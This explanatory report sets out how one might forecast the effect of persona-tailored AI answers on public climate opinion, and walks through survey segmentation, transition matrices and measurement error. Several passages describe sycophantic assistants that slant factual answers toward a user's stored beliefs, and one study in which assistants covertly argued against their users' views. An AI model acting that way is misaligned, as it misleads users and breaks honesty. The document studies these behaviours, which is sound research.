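# Forecasting how personalized AI answers shift public opinion on climate and other contested science

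## What is being forecast, and the terms needed to follow it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language, and many now adapt their answers to the person asking. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), defines personalisation as a system adapting its behaviour to information it has access to, or can infer, about an individual user. This is often useful. A vegetarian who wants dinner ideas, for example, doesn't have to mention their diet every time. But an assistant with a record of someone's politics might also adapt its answer to whether humans are warming the planet, even though the correct answer is the same for everyone. If enough people received answers adapted to their politics, average opinion in a country could shift, or its existing camps could move further apart.

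No published study has measured that whole effect. Schäfer, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the research and found a growing number of randomized trials, typically with follow-ups of weeks to a few months, but little evidence on repeated use in ordinary life. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the effect from parts that different researchers measured in different people, often on subjects other than climate.

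### Contested science

Contested science means questions that divide the public even though most relevant scientists agree on the answer. The standard example is whether humans are causing the present warming. The term is slightly awkward because it can suggest that the scientists disagree.

A forecast has to separate these from other kinds of questions that come up in conversations about climate. Some are scientifically open, such as how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide will eventually bring, or how fast the West Antarctic ice sheet will retreat. Experts answer these with a range, and a good answer reports that range. Others are policy choices, such as whether to tax carbon or how much people alive now owe to people born in 2100. Evidence can inform these choices but can't settle them, because they also depend on values.

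AI companies make a similar division in the rules they write for their models. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions. On moral questions, the assistant was to present relevant context, generally without taking a stance. Where a topic has several perspectives, it was to give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidential support. Different climate questions fall under each of these rules.

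This distinction determines what counts as distortion. If an assistant tells a conservative user that scientists are split on whether humans cause warming, the answer is false, and a researcher can score it that way. If it quotes the low end of a published range to one user and the high end to another, each answer may be accurate while the two together are misleading. If it stresses the cost of a carbon tax to someone who cares about household bills, it may be answering that person's question.

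Real prompts mix settled claims, uncertain claims and value judgments. For example, "Is it worth paying more for electricity to stop warming?" involves the settled claim that carbon dioxide warms the planet, the uncertain question of how much damage a given cut in emissions would avoid, and a judgment about whether the benefit is worth the price. Survey items differ in the same way, with belief in human causation, worry, and support for a policy as separate outcomes. An answer might change one without changing the others, so forecasters have to specify which outcome they are predicting.

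### How an assistant comes to tailor an answer

The most visible route to a personalized answer is custom instructions, which a user writes once and which then apply across conversations. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes them as direct guidance about what the assistant should know and how it should respond. A user might write "I raise cattle in Kansas, keep it short" or "I'm tired of climate alarmism." With the second, the user comes close to asking for a slanted answer. The 2025 Model Spec left room for that, since objectivity was the default but users could customize the assistant to match preferred viewpoints.

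Stored memory needs no such deliberate step. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved details, files and, depending on plan and region, connected apps such as Gmail, and it selects what seems relevant to the question. Users can inspect some of this, though OpenAI warns that the list of sources under a reply may not show every factor that shaped it. Memory can also influence the wording of a web search. In OpenAI's examples, a user's location or diet helps to find a restaurant. The same mechanism could in principle send two people who ask the same climate question to different sources before the model starts writing its answer.

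A model can also personalize its answers using cues in the conversation itself. Someone who writes "climate hoax" or "climate crisis" reveals a good deal about their views, and an earlier question about hunting permits or bicycle lanes may reveal something too. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real interactions from 38 people and found that models reflected a user's viewpoint more only when they could accurately infer it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses synthetic personas and varies the stored profile and the conversation history separately to distinguish their effects.

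Anyone who wants a comparison group could use ChatGPT's temporary chat, which works without memories or custom instructions. Its answers are less tailored, but they may still differ from one user to the next because each user's phrasing can reveal information about that user.

### Tone, emphasis and fact

Suppose the Kansas rancher asks whether humans are causing global warming. The assistant might say yes and explain it through drought and pasture, whereas it would use sea level for someone in Miami. Or it might say yes in one line and then spend four paragraphs on natural climate cycles. Every sentence in that second answer could be true, and the rancher would still get the wrong idea of the balance of evidence. Or the assistant might say that scientists disagree, which is false.

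A persona-tailored answer is one that changes in content, emphasis or sources because of what the assistant knows or infers about the user. The four paragraphs on natural cycles and the false claim of disagreement both qualify, but the drought example does not. The boundary is not always clear, because a choice of examples can also be a choice of emphasis, and developers' instructions can cross it almost unnoticed. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes two prompts that illustrate this. The "ordinary" prompt lets the model personalize framing or examples on factual questions even if the core answer is the same for everyone, and the "aggressive" prompt tells the model to tailor emphasis as well.

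Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated or presumed view at the expense of accuracy. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of long-term memory in assistants, measures the form most relevant here. It uses questions whose proper answers are neutral, factual and independent of the user's beliefs, and counts a failure when the model slants its reply toward the user because of a stored belief or identity. *OP-Bench* (2026) adds the case in which a model accepts a false statement that the user merely implied. The 2025 Model Spec prohibited this kind of behavior by requiring that the factual parts of an answer to an objective question not vary with the user's phrasing. OpenAI has since revised the document, and published a reorganized version in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared that version with an earlier one and found several new pages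 on context, which tell the model to adjust to a user's history without overgeneralizing from it.

A model can become warmer toward a user without agreeing more with the user's factual claims, so a forecaster cannot use a measure of one as a stand-in for the other. Jain and Park found that a memory profile raised one model's overly affirmative responses by 45%. But *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that personalization increased emotional validation without systematically making models agree with users' wrong answers to exam questions. Eight of nine models showed no significant difference on philosophy questions, and seven of nine showed none on law questions. Neither paper's result is about climate.

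### The quantity to forecast

The forecast estimates how much average opinion and the opinion gap between groups would differ between two scenarios for the same population over the same period. In the first, assistants tailor their answers about contested science to the user's persona. In the second, everyone who asks the same question gets the same claims, emphasis and sources. Tone may vary in both scenarios.

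An invented example shows why it needs both. Suppose opinion is a score from 0 to 100 for agreement that humans cause warming, and the population has two groups of equal size.

| | Group A | Group B | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for everyone | 80 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Tailored answers | 81 | 39 | 60 | 42 |
| Effect of tailoring | +1 | −1 | 0 | +2 |

A forecaster who looked only at the average would report that nothing happened.

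The forecast compares opinion under tailored answers with opinion under uniform answers, not with opinion today or in a world without assistants. Schäfer and colleagues describe several experiments in which conversations with a chatbot reduced climate skepticism, at least for a while, so an accurate standard answer may also move people. Suppose Group B starts at 38, and uniform answers would raise it to 40 but tailored answers raise it only to 39. Nobody in the group became more skeptical, and a before-and-after survey would show progress, but the effect of tailoring is still −1. Tailoring could also have a positive effect, because an answer that keeps its claims accurate but gives most of its space to a person's particular doubt might persuade better than the standard one.

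Five factors link a change in AI answers to a change in public opinion. The first is who the people are, usually described by segments such as the Six Americas, which sort US adults from Alarmed to Dismissive. The second is the exposure rate, the average number of climate conversations with an assistant per adult per month. The third is how much the answer changes with the asker, which researchers audit by putting one question to a model under different user profiles. The fourth is how much the changed answer shifts the reader's opinion, first after one exposure and then after repeated ones. The fifth is how much of that shift remains weeks or months later. Each factor limits the effect of those after it, so a large effect in the laboratory produces little change in the population if hardly anyone asks.

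### Receiving and accepting a message

To be persuaded, a person must first receive a message and then accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) takes this account from political scientist John Zaller's 1992 work on mass opinion. Most persuasion experiments pay people to read the message, so they measure only whether people accept it.

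In one of Chen and colleagues' survey experiments, a chatbot moved opinion on an immigration policy by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, about as much as a video of a human advocate did (0.349). They still concluded that chatbots did not then pose a substantial threat of mass persuasion, because campaigns had no easy way to get large numbers of voters to talk to one.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested both steps under conditions closer to normal use. The researchers gave 3,160 people a working assistant and instructed some users' assistants to argue quietly against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Those assistants raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and never raised it with four in ten of their users during the eight weeks. This was despite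 the researchers choosing a topic that could come up often, paying participants to keep chatting, and adding features that encouraged talk about the economy.

A person receives a tailored climate answer only if they ask, the assistant has or infers information about them, and the answer differs as a result. Acceptance may also work differently. Velez and colleagues' assistant argued against its users, whereas a sycophantic one favors what they already think. People probably resist a sycophantic assistant less, but it also has less room to change their views. This is a conjecture that the experiment does not test.

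How often people ask and how much an answer moves them are also unlikely to be independent. Velez and colleagues note that people who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, whose attitudes tend to be the hardest to change. If the same holds for climate, multiplying the average rate of asking by the average effect of an answer would overstate the result, because the people who ask most would change their views least. A forecast therefore has to multiply the two within each group before combining the results.

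### Units and two kinds of effect

Studies measure opinion on different scales, so researchers convert their results into standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) is the typical spread of answers in a population. If answers on a 100-point scale have an SD of 30, an effect of 0.1 SD is 3 points.

The conversion depends on the population. Among people who already largely agree, the SD might be 15, so the same 3 points would be 0.2 SD. Points on a scale also differ from percentage points of people. In Velez and colleagues' study, a single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. When they recoded one survey item as a yes-or-no vote, the shift was 21 percentage points. That figure counts people whose answers crossed the cutoff between yes and no, so it depends on how many started near the cutoff.

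When only some of the people assigned to a treatment receive it, an experiment can give two estimates of its effect, and confusing them leads to wrong forecasts. In a hypothetical experiment with 1,000 people, a researcher randomly gives 500 of them an assistant that tailors its climate answers and gives the other 500 one that does not. Only 100 people in the first group ever ask about climate. At the end, the first group averages 61 on the 100-point scale and the second averages 60.

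The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned to the treatment, whether or not the person received it. Here it is 1 point. The complier effect is the estimated effect on those who received the treatment because they were assigned to it. If the 400 who never asked did not move, the 100 who did must account for the whole difference, so the researcher divides by the share treated:

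complier effect = intent-to-treat effect ÷ share who received the treatment because of assignment = 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5 points

Comparing the 100 askers directly with the 400 others would be misleading, because people who ask about climate differ from people who don't even before an assistant answers them. The division avoids that problem, but it requires assuming that assignment affects opinion only through the tailored answers and that it makes no one less likely to receive them.

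In the stealth experiment, Velez and colleagues estimated an intent-to-treat effect of 0.034 SD. Assignment raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the intent-to-treat effect by that increase gives a complier effect of 0.068 SD. The division doubles the uncertainty as well as the estimate. The 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.069 for the intent-to-treat effect and from zero to 0.136 for the complier effect.

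The right effect estimate for a forecast depends on what the forecaster will multiply it by. An intent-to-treat effect already reflects the share of people in the experiment who received the message, so multiplying it by an exposure rate counts receipt twice. A forecaster can multiply a complier effect by the exposure rate in the real population, assuming that the people who received the message in the trial resemble those who would encounter it unprompted. That is a strong assumption for a trial that paid its participants to hold at least ten conversations a week.

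## Climate opinion segments and how people move between them

A forecaster who multiplies exposure by effect within each group needs groups whose members think alike about climate. *Identifying Like-Minded Audiences for Global Warming Public Engagement Campaigns* (Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2011) derived the best-known set, the Six Americas, from a survey of 2,164 US adults in the autumn of 2008. The groups run from Alarmed through Concerned, Cautious, Disengaged and Doubtful to Dismissive. Their sizes show how many people hold each set of views at one moment. But people also change groups, or appear to, and large numbers did so before AI assistants were available.

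### From 36 answers to six groups

The 2008 questionnaire took about 50 minutes, so the researchers split it into two sessions. They measured 306 variables and used 36 of them to form the groups. Those 36 covered beliefs about warming, involvement in the issue (such as worry, or how often people talked about it), behavior, and what people wanted government, companies and citizens to do.

The sorting method was latent class analysis. It assumes that the population consists of a fixed number of hidden groups, each with its own typical pattern of answers. Nobody observes the groups directly. The software looks for the group sizes and answer patterns that would make the observed answers most likely. In the standard version of the method, answers are independent of each other within a group, so the probability of one person's full set of answers is:

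P(answers) = sum over all groups of [group size × P(answer 1 | group) × P(answer 2 | group) × …]

The software starts from random guesses for the groups' sizes and patterns. It calculates how likely each respondent is to belong to each group, re-estimates the sizes and patterns from those probabilities, and repeats this until the fit stops improving. It can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so Maibach and colleagues ran it from 5,000 random starting points.

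A cut-down example shows how one person gets a group. Suppose only the Cautious and the Doubtful existed, and the survey had two questions. In 2008 the Cautious were 18.7% of adults, and the Doubtful were 10.6%. Among the Cautious, 49% said humans cause warming and 37% said most scientists think it is happening. Among the Doubtful, the figures were 8% and 11%. For someone who rejects both statements, the calculation is:

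Cautious: 0.187 × 0.51 × 0.63 = 0.060

Doubtful: 0.106 × 0.92 × 0.89 = 0.087

Dividing each number by their sum gives a 59% chance that this person is Doubtful and a 41% chance that they are Cautious. Someone who accepts human causation but not the scientific agreement would have an 88% chance of being Cautious. Thirty-six answers leave much less doubt than two, but the result is still a probability, and some people are close to the boundary between two segments.

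The number of segments was partly a matter of judgment. Maibach and colleagues tried five, six and seven. Seven fitted the data slightly better, but they chose six because those groups were easier to interpret. Morrison, Parton and Hine (2018), in *Increasing belief but issue fatigue*, also chose six for their Australian data, although larger numbers generally fitted better. The segments are therefore a convenient summary of opinion, and someone who moves from one to another may have changed their mind only a little.

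| Segment | Share of US adults, 2008 | Say humans cause warming | Say most scientists think it is happening | Unwilling to change opinion (higher = less willing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 18% | 88% | 80% | 3.77 |
| Concerned | 33% | 79% | 64% | 2.95 |
| Cautious | 19% | 49% | 37% | 2.41 |
| Disengaged | 12% | 39% | 23% | 2.16 |
| Doubtful | 11% | 8% | 11% | 3.02 |
| Dismissive | 7% | 1% | 8% | 3.69 |

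The last column matters for persuasion because it shows how firmly each of the six groups holds its opinions. The people at the two ends were the most attached to theirs, and the Disengaged, who often answered "don't know", were the least.

Maibach and colleagues also tested whether the segments predicted support for nine specific climate policies. Segment membership alone explained 41% of the variation in support, political ideology 12%, and demographics about 1%. The comparison somewhat favors the segments, because the 36 variables already included general questions about what society should do. Still, an assistant that guesses a user's climate views from their politics is relying on fairly weak evidence.

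Later US surveys used a formula to assign people to the 2008 groups instead of repeating the whole analysis. The formula was 91% accurate with all 36 variables and 84% accurate with 15. Keeping the same groups makes their sizes comparable over time, but Liu, Shryane and Elliot (2022) point out in *Attitudes to climate change risk* that a fixed set cannot show whether old groups have merged or split. The set also may not fit other countries. Researchers who segmented German opinion with similar questions found five groups and no Dismissive one.

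### What four questions can and cannot tell

Even 15 questions are too many for most experiments. In *Six Americas short survey*, Chryst, Marlon and colleagues (2018) reduced them to four, creating a tool called SASSY. They ranked the 15 questions by how well each predicted a person's segment, then added them one at a time until the model classified roughly 70% of each segment correctly. The four questions cover how worried people are about global warming, how much they think it will harm them personally, how much they think it will harm future generations, and how important the issue is to them.

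None of the four SASSY questions is about whether humans cause warming. An AI answer could change someone's view on this without changing their SASSY segment, so an experimenter who wants to detect such a change has to ask about it separately.

SASSY also misclassifies some people. Chryst and colleagues tested it on respondents whose answers they had not used to build it, and compared its labels with those from the full questionnaire. Each row below shows the percentage of one segment's members that SASSY assigned to each segment. The paper prints the share of Disengaged people labeled Doubtful as 0.013, but the figures add up only if it is 0.13.

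| Segment from the full questionnaire | SASSY: Alarmed | Concerned | Cautious | Disengaged | Doubtful | Dismissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 73 | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Concerned | 9 | 73 | 16 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 1 | 16 | 71 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Disengaged | 0 | 5 | 0 | 82 | 13 | 0 |
| Doubtful | 1 | 1 | 14 | 6 | 70 | 8 |
| Dismissive | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 11 | 87 |

The errors make segments look more alike than they are, even though most put people in a neighboring segment. With the 2008 segment sizes, only about 63% of the people whom SASSY labels Doubtful would be Doubtful on the full questionnaire. About 17% would be Cautious, 13% Disengaged and 7% Dismissive. Among those it labels Cautious, about 7% would be Doubtful.

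Suppose that tailored answers lower belief in human causation by 4 points among the Doubtful and have no effect on anyone else. A researcher using SASSY would measure a drop of about 2.5 points among people it classifies as Doubtful and 0.3 among those it classifies as Cautious. The measured difference between the two segments would be 2.2 points instead of the true 4, so anyone who then weights effects by segment would start from estimates that are too similar.

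If the error rates are known, a researcher can estimate the true effects from the measured ones, although this increases the uncertainty. The rates also have to hold in the new sample, which they may not. In a telephone survey in Colorado, SASSY correctly identified only 62% of the Disengaged, possibly because people are less likely to say "don't know" to an interviewer.

### The latest US figures

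*Global Warming's Six Americas, Fall 2024*, by Leiserowitz, Maibach and Rosenthal, reports the newest segment sizes. The Alarmed grew from 15% of adults in 2014 to 26% in 2024, while the Cautious shrank from 23% to 18%. The Alarmed and Concerned together rose from 47% to 54%, so the Concerned alone fell from about 32% to 28%. The other three segments stayed about the same size.

*Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) has more recent numbers on individual beliefs, from an April 2026 survey of 1,068 adults by researchers at Yale and George Mason University. They found that 68% thought global warming was happening and 16% thought it was not. Humans were mostly the cause according to 59%, while 27% said the cause was mostly natural. Only 54% knew that most scientists think warming is happening, and 25% believed there was a lot of disagreement. Two-thirds were at least somewhat worried.

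The share of Americans who attribute warming to humans depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. The Pew Research Center's 2026 survey found that 48% of Americans thought the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity, as the National Center for Science Education reports in *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change*. That is 11 points below the Yale and George Mason figure. Pew asked people to choose among statements that combined whether the Earth is warming with why. The usual Yale and George Mason question asks people to assume that warming is happening and then name the cause, so people who doubt the warming can still choose a human cause. A forecaster who took a starting figure from one survey and an endpoint from the other could mistake a difference in wording for a change in opinion.

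Sampling error is another limit. Each survey in the Yale and George Mason series has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the margin on a change between two of them is about 4. A shift of a point or two, whether caused by AI or something else, would be hard to distinguish from sampling error.

### Climate skeptics are often not vaccine skeptics

In *Comparative analysis of Australian climate change and COVID-19 vaccine audience segments*, Richardson, Thaker and Holmes (2023) tested whether the same segments work for different kinds of contested science. They studied 1,054 Australians around the time vaccines were becoming available. They sorted people into climate segments with SASSY and into five vaccine segments, from Enthusiasts to Skeptics, based on their attitudes, perceived social norms and intentions.

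The climate and vaccine segments were only weakly associated, with a Cramér's V of 0.146 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Vaccine Enthusiasts were the largest vaccine group among both the climate Alarmed (38%) and the Dismissive (35%). The people least keen on the vaccine tended to be in the middle of the climate range. Outright vaccine Skeptics were more common among the Dismissive (19%) than among the Alarmed (7%).

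This may be partly because deciding whether to get a new vaccine involves judging a personal risk, while most people face no such immediate decision about climate change. Either way, a forecast about vaccine opinion needs its own segments, and an assistant that assumes a climate skeptic distrusts science in general will often be wrong.

### Why segment sizes hide most of the movement

The Alarmed segment may have grown because Concerned people became Alarmed and some Cautious people became Concerned. The segment sizes alone can't confirm this, because the surveys mostly questioned different people each time. Until the end of 2018, nobody took part in the Yale and George Mason series more than once. The rules have since loosened, but only 298 of the 1,068 respondents in April 2026 had taken part before.

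The Australian surveys also show only the net change in each segment's size. Morrison and colleagues surveyed 1,927 people in 2011 and 2,503 in 2016. The Doubtful and Dismissive together fell from 28% to 20%, and the Cautious and Disengaged rose from 27% to 33%. The fall in the Doubtful and Dismissive could mean that 8% of Australians left those segments and none joined, or that 18% left and 10% joined. A forecaster would draw very different conclusions from these two cases about how easily people move between segments.

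Opinion can also change within a segment. Over those five years, the share who said climate change was mostly human-caused rose from 18% to 41% among the Australian Disengaged and from 45% to 67% among the Cautious. A forecaster who tracked only segment sizes would miss these changes in the belief at issue.

To see who changed their views, researchers need a panel study, in which they survey the same people repeatedly. A University of Oklahoma team ran an unusually frequent one, surveying households four times a year from 2014 to 2018. The core sample was about 1,500 households drawn from a random sample of Oklahoma addresses. Jenkins-Smith, Ripberger and colleagues report in *Living the recurring dream* that average belief in human-caused climate change stayed stable, while many individuals changed their answers and how sure they were of them.

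Beliefs were less stable on the political right than on the left. They varied most among Republicans and conservatives who knew that most climate scientists had concluded the climate was changing, and among those who paid the most attention to the issue. This suggests that people's views are less fixed than a division into two camps implies. It also seems to conflict with the 2008 survey, in which the Dismissive said they were very unwilling to change their opinion, though the two studies measured different things in different people.

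The panel doesn't establish that conservatives would be the easiest to persuade with a tailored answer. Someone whose answers change between surveys might be open to new information, or might return to their usual view whatever answer an assistant gives.

The New Zealand study is far larger and longer. Milfont, Sibley and Osborne, in *Ideological underpinnings of climate change beliefs*, analyzed 14 annual surveys from 2009 to 2022. At least one survey was answered by 72,910 people, and a little over half of them answered three or more. Respondents used a scale from 1 to 7 to answer two questions, whether climate change is real and whether humans cause it. Women's average rose from 5.20 to 5.98, and men's from 4.92 to 5.61.

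That is a rise of roughly 0.04 SD a year. Velez and colleagues estimated a similar effect, 0.034 SD, from assigning people to eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion on another subject. The New Zealand trend is only approximate because the study lost many of its early participants and recruited new ones, so some of the rise may reflect changes in who answered. Still, the comparison suggests that a plausible AI effect could be about as large as the change in opinion over one ordinary year.

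### A transition matrix, worked through

Liu and colleagues used the UK Household Longitudinal Study, a yearly survey of the same households. They compared how people responded in 2012–14 and in 2018–20 to five statements, including one that the "environmental crisis" has been greatly exaggerated. They grouped people using k-means clustering, which puts each person in the group whose average answers are closest to their own, and found three groups in both periods. The Sceptical played down the risk, and the Concerned took it seriously. The Paradoxical mostly expected climate change to affect the UK within 30 years but were more inclined than the other groups to think it was too late to do anything.

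A transition matrix gives the probability that a person who starts in one group will be in a given group at the next survey. This one covers the 21,775 people with usable answers in both periods.

| Group in 2012–14 | People | Sceptical in 2018–20 | Concerned in 2018–20 | Paradoxical in 2018–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 4,296 | 37.1% | 19.6% | 43.2% |
| Concerned | 8,433 | 4.7% | 71.6% | 23.8% |
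| Paradoxical | 9,046 | 13.2% | 33.3% | 53.6% |

Liu and colleagues write that over half of the Paradoxical moved to the Concerned group, but their own counts give a third.

To get the later size of a group, a forecaster multiplies each starting share by the probability of moving into that group and adds the results. The starting shares were 19.7% Sceptical, 38.7% Concerned and 41.5% Paradoxical. For the Concerned this gives:

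0.197 × 0.196 + 0.387 × 0.716 + 0.415 × 0.333 = 0.454

The Concerned grew from 38.7% to 45.4% between the two surveys. By the same calculation, the Sceptical made up 14.6% at the second survey and the Paradoxical 40.0%. No group's share changed by as much as 7 percentage points, even though 9,296 people (43%) were in a different group at the second survey, because most of the moves cancelled out. For example, 3,008 people went from Paradoxical to Concerned, and 2,003 went the other way.

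A forecaster could apply the matrix again to project about six more years, which would give about 13% Sceptical, 49% Concerned and 39% Paradoxical. This is a rough estimate of where opinion was heading without AI influence. It assumes that the same rates continue and that a person's next move depends only on their present group. The second assumption is doubtful, since a lifelong skeptic who moved to the Concerned group is probably more likely to become Sceptical again than someone who has always been Concerned is to become Sceptical.

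The matrix has other weaknesses. Of the more than 38,000 people who gave usable answers in the first period, those who also did so in the second were more likely to be concerned from the start (38.7%, against 35.4% of everyone). The researchers also formed the groups separately in each period, so a few people may have changed groups because a boundary moved. The biggest problem is that some of the 43% probably hadn't changed their minds.

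### Telling real change from measurement error

People answer survey questions inconsistently because they hesitate between "somewhat" and "very" worried, misread a question or click in a hurry. Anyone near the boundary between two segments can therefore appear to switch without changing their views.

Suppose there are two groups of equal size, nobody's opinion ever changes, and a survey taken twice puts each person in the right group 85% of the time. A person appears to switch groups if exactly one of the two results is wrong, which has a probability of 2 × 0.85 × 0.15, or about 26%. About a quarter of the population therefore seems to have moved, while the group sizes stay the same.

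The Six Americas segments show a similar pattern. Chryst and colleagues gave SASSY twice, 14 to 21 days apart, to 241 people in the untreated control group of an experiment. Only 76% of the Alarmed, 69% of the Cautious and 59% of the Concerned got the same label the second time. Among the Dismissive, a small group, 45% did, and a quarter came out as Concerned. The correlation between the two sets of labels was 0.66. Yet when Maibach and colleagues compared two national surveys taken within a month of each other, every segment was within 3 points of its earlier size, because errors in individual labels mostly cancel out in the totals.

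Researchers can't tell from two surveys how much of the switching is real and how much is error, but they can with a third. If all the switching is error, answers from the first and third surveys should agree as well as answers from the first and second, because people are no more likely to misread a question after a longer gap. If opinions are really changing, agreement should fall as the gap grows.

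This can be put in numbers. Let reliability be the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people, and let stability be the correlation between people's true opinions at two surveys. If reliability is the same each time, the correlations between the answers are:

surveys 1 and 2: r₁₂ = reliability × stability₁₂

surveys 2 and 3: r₂₃ = reliability × stability₂₃

surveys 1 and 3: r₁₃ = reliability × stability₁₂ × stability₂₃

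Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only the reliability:

reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ ÷ r₁₃

In the three invented cases below, the correlation between consecutive surveys is always 0.60, so a researcher with only two surveys could not tell the cases apart.

| r₁₂ and r₂₃ | r₁₃ | Reliability | Stability between neighboring surveys | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | All error, no real change |
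| 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.90 | Mostly error, some real change |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.60 | All real change |

The calculation also assumes that errors in one survey are unrelated to errors in the next, which doesn't hold for people who remember and repeat their earlier answers. And it assumes that if we knew someone's true opinion at the second survey, knowing their true opinion at the first would not help predict their true opinion at the third. But it would help for people who drift away from a settled view and later return to it.

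That second case is a problem for a forecast about AI. Suppose someone has a persuasive conversation with an assistant, becomes more doubtful for a month, and then returns to their old opinion. If one of three yearly surveys falls in that month, the change looks like a mistake. Three surveys can separate error from lasting change, but separating it from a change that fades between surveys requires more frequent surveys or other evidence of careless answering. The Oklahoma team surveyed every season and used measures of attention and response time to account for error, which made them more confident in their finding about the political right.

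The UK study can't make the separation for its three groups. An earlier wave of the household survey also asked about climate, but its yes-or-no answers don't match the later five-point scales. The New Zealand researchers had 14 surveys, and their model estimates a stable long-run level for each person and tracks departures from it. About a third of a departure in one year carried over to the next (0.324 for women and 0.332 for men). The model has no separate term for measurement error, so the departures include careless answers, which don't carry over, as well as real changes of mind. Real changes may therefore last longer than the one-third figure implies.

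### Ordinary movement as the baseline for AI

All of the UK data and most of the New Zealand data predate the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Millions of people changed their answers about climate without chatbots, and average opinion in both countries moved toward accepting the science. A forecaster who compared opinion before and after assistants became popular would credit the assistants with a trend that was already under way.

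Trends in climate opinion can also be uneven. Maibach and colleagues found that the Alarmed shrank sharply and the Dismissive grew between late 2008 and late 2009, then both partly recovered by mid-2010. They suspected that the causes were the recession, hostile coverage of stolen emails between climate scientists, and industry-funded campaigns. More recently, the Yale and George Mason researchers report that 39% of Americans in April 2026 heard about climate change in the media at least once a month, down from a peak of 57% earlier in the decade. AI assistants spread over the same years, so a change in opinion during this period could come from the drop in media exposure, from AI assistants, or from something else.

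Measurement error can also bias experiments that recruit skeptics. A survey labels people Dismissive partly because of their views and partly because of how they happened to answer that day, so on average they will look less extreme at the next survey even if nothing has changed their views. In the SASSY retest, more than half of the Dismissive respondents had moved to a less dismissive label within three weeks. If they had talked to a chatbot in the meantime, a study without a control group would have made the chatbot look very persuasive.

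The same caution applies to older forms of persuasion. Morrison and colleagues describe a study in which US high school students answered the Six Americas questions a few days before and after a 50-minute presentation on climate science. Afterwards, 38% were in a more engaged segment and 13% were in a less engaged one. The presentation probably helped, but it is unlikely to have made 13% of the students less engaged. Some of the movement in both directions must have come from students answering inconsistently, but the study had no comparison group to show how much.

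The effect of tailoring is a change in the transition matrix's probabilities. Suppose tailored answers had reduced the share of Sceptical people in the UK who became Concerned from 19.6% to 17.6%, and the people who no longer switched had stayed Sceptical. Since the Sceptical were 19.7% of the sample, the final share of the Concerned would have been 0.4 points lower, at 45.0% instead of 45.4%. The Concerned would still have grown by more than 6 points, and about 42% of people would still have changed groups. Detecting the 0.4-point difference would require a comparison with similar people who received uniform answers.

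## How often people ask AI assistants about climate

Tailored answers can change someone's chance of moving between segments only if that person asks an assistant about climate. The most direct counts come from two older public collections of conversations, in which roughly one or two conversations in a thousand were about climate. Company reports and surveys are more recent, but they cover broader topics such as politics.

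### Where usage figures come from

AI companies hold the most data. They have a model read and label a sample of conversations, then publish the share under each label but keep the conversations private. In the June report of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) labeled conversations by the kind of request, what the model produced, and the purpose (work, study or personal). Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, classified 15 million interactions with the Gemini app, the Gemini API and AI Mode (Google's conversational search).

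Such figures describe one company's users, and often only some of them. TechInformed reports that the Google study left out Workspace, Gemini Enterprise and the content of paid API use. The study's categories are also too broad to isolate political questions, according to *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis in the newsletter Free Systems.

Labeling errors are a bigger problem for rare topics than for common ones. Suppose 0.2% of conversations are really about climate, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 0.2% of all the others by mistake. It would report:

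0.002 × 0.90 + 0.998 × 0.002 = 0.0038

The classifier would flag 0.38% of conversations as being about climate, almost twice the true share, and more than half of those would have nothing to do with climate. The same accuracy would be good enough for measuring how many people ask for help with writing.

Surveys include people who use any company's assistant and people who use none. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 whether, how often and why they use chatbots. But respondents have to remember what they did, and pollsters rarely ask about particular subjects. A direct question about climate would probably produce an overestimate, because people sometimes present themselves as greener than they are. The Reuters Institute warns about this bias in its *Climate change and news audiences report 2025* (2025).

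Some researchers ask people to export and donate their chat logs. These logs show what each person asked and how often, but they come only from people willing to share them, and donors can delete conversations first. Public datasets also contain real prompts, which anyone can read and reclassify. The people who wrote those prompts agreed to let others see them, so they may have avoided private or embarrassing subjects.

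### What share of conversations is about climate

The two direct counts come from Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*. They used a model to remove conversations unrelated to climate from two public datasets, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. After cleaning, 1,706 conversations remained from WildChat and 1,331 from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Each dataset nominally holds a million conversations, so about 0.17% and 0.13% were related to climate.

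These conversations are at least two years old and come from many countries. Liu, Xie and Jiang caution that the users were self-selected and mostly wrote in English. They kept only the first prompt of each conversation, so they may have missed people who raised climate later, for example after asking about a heating bill.

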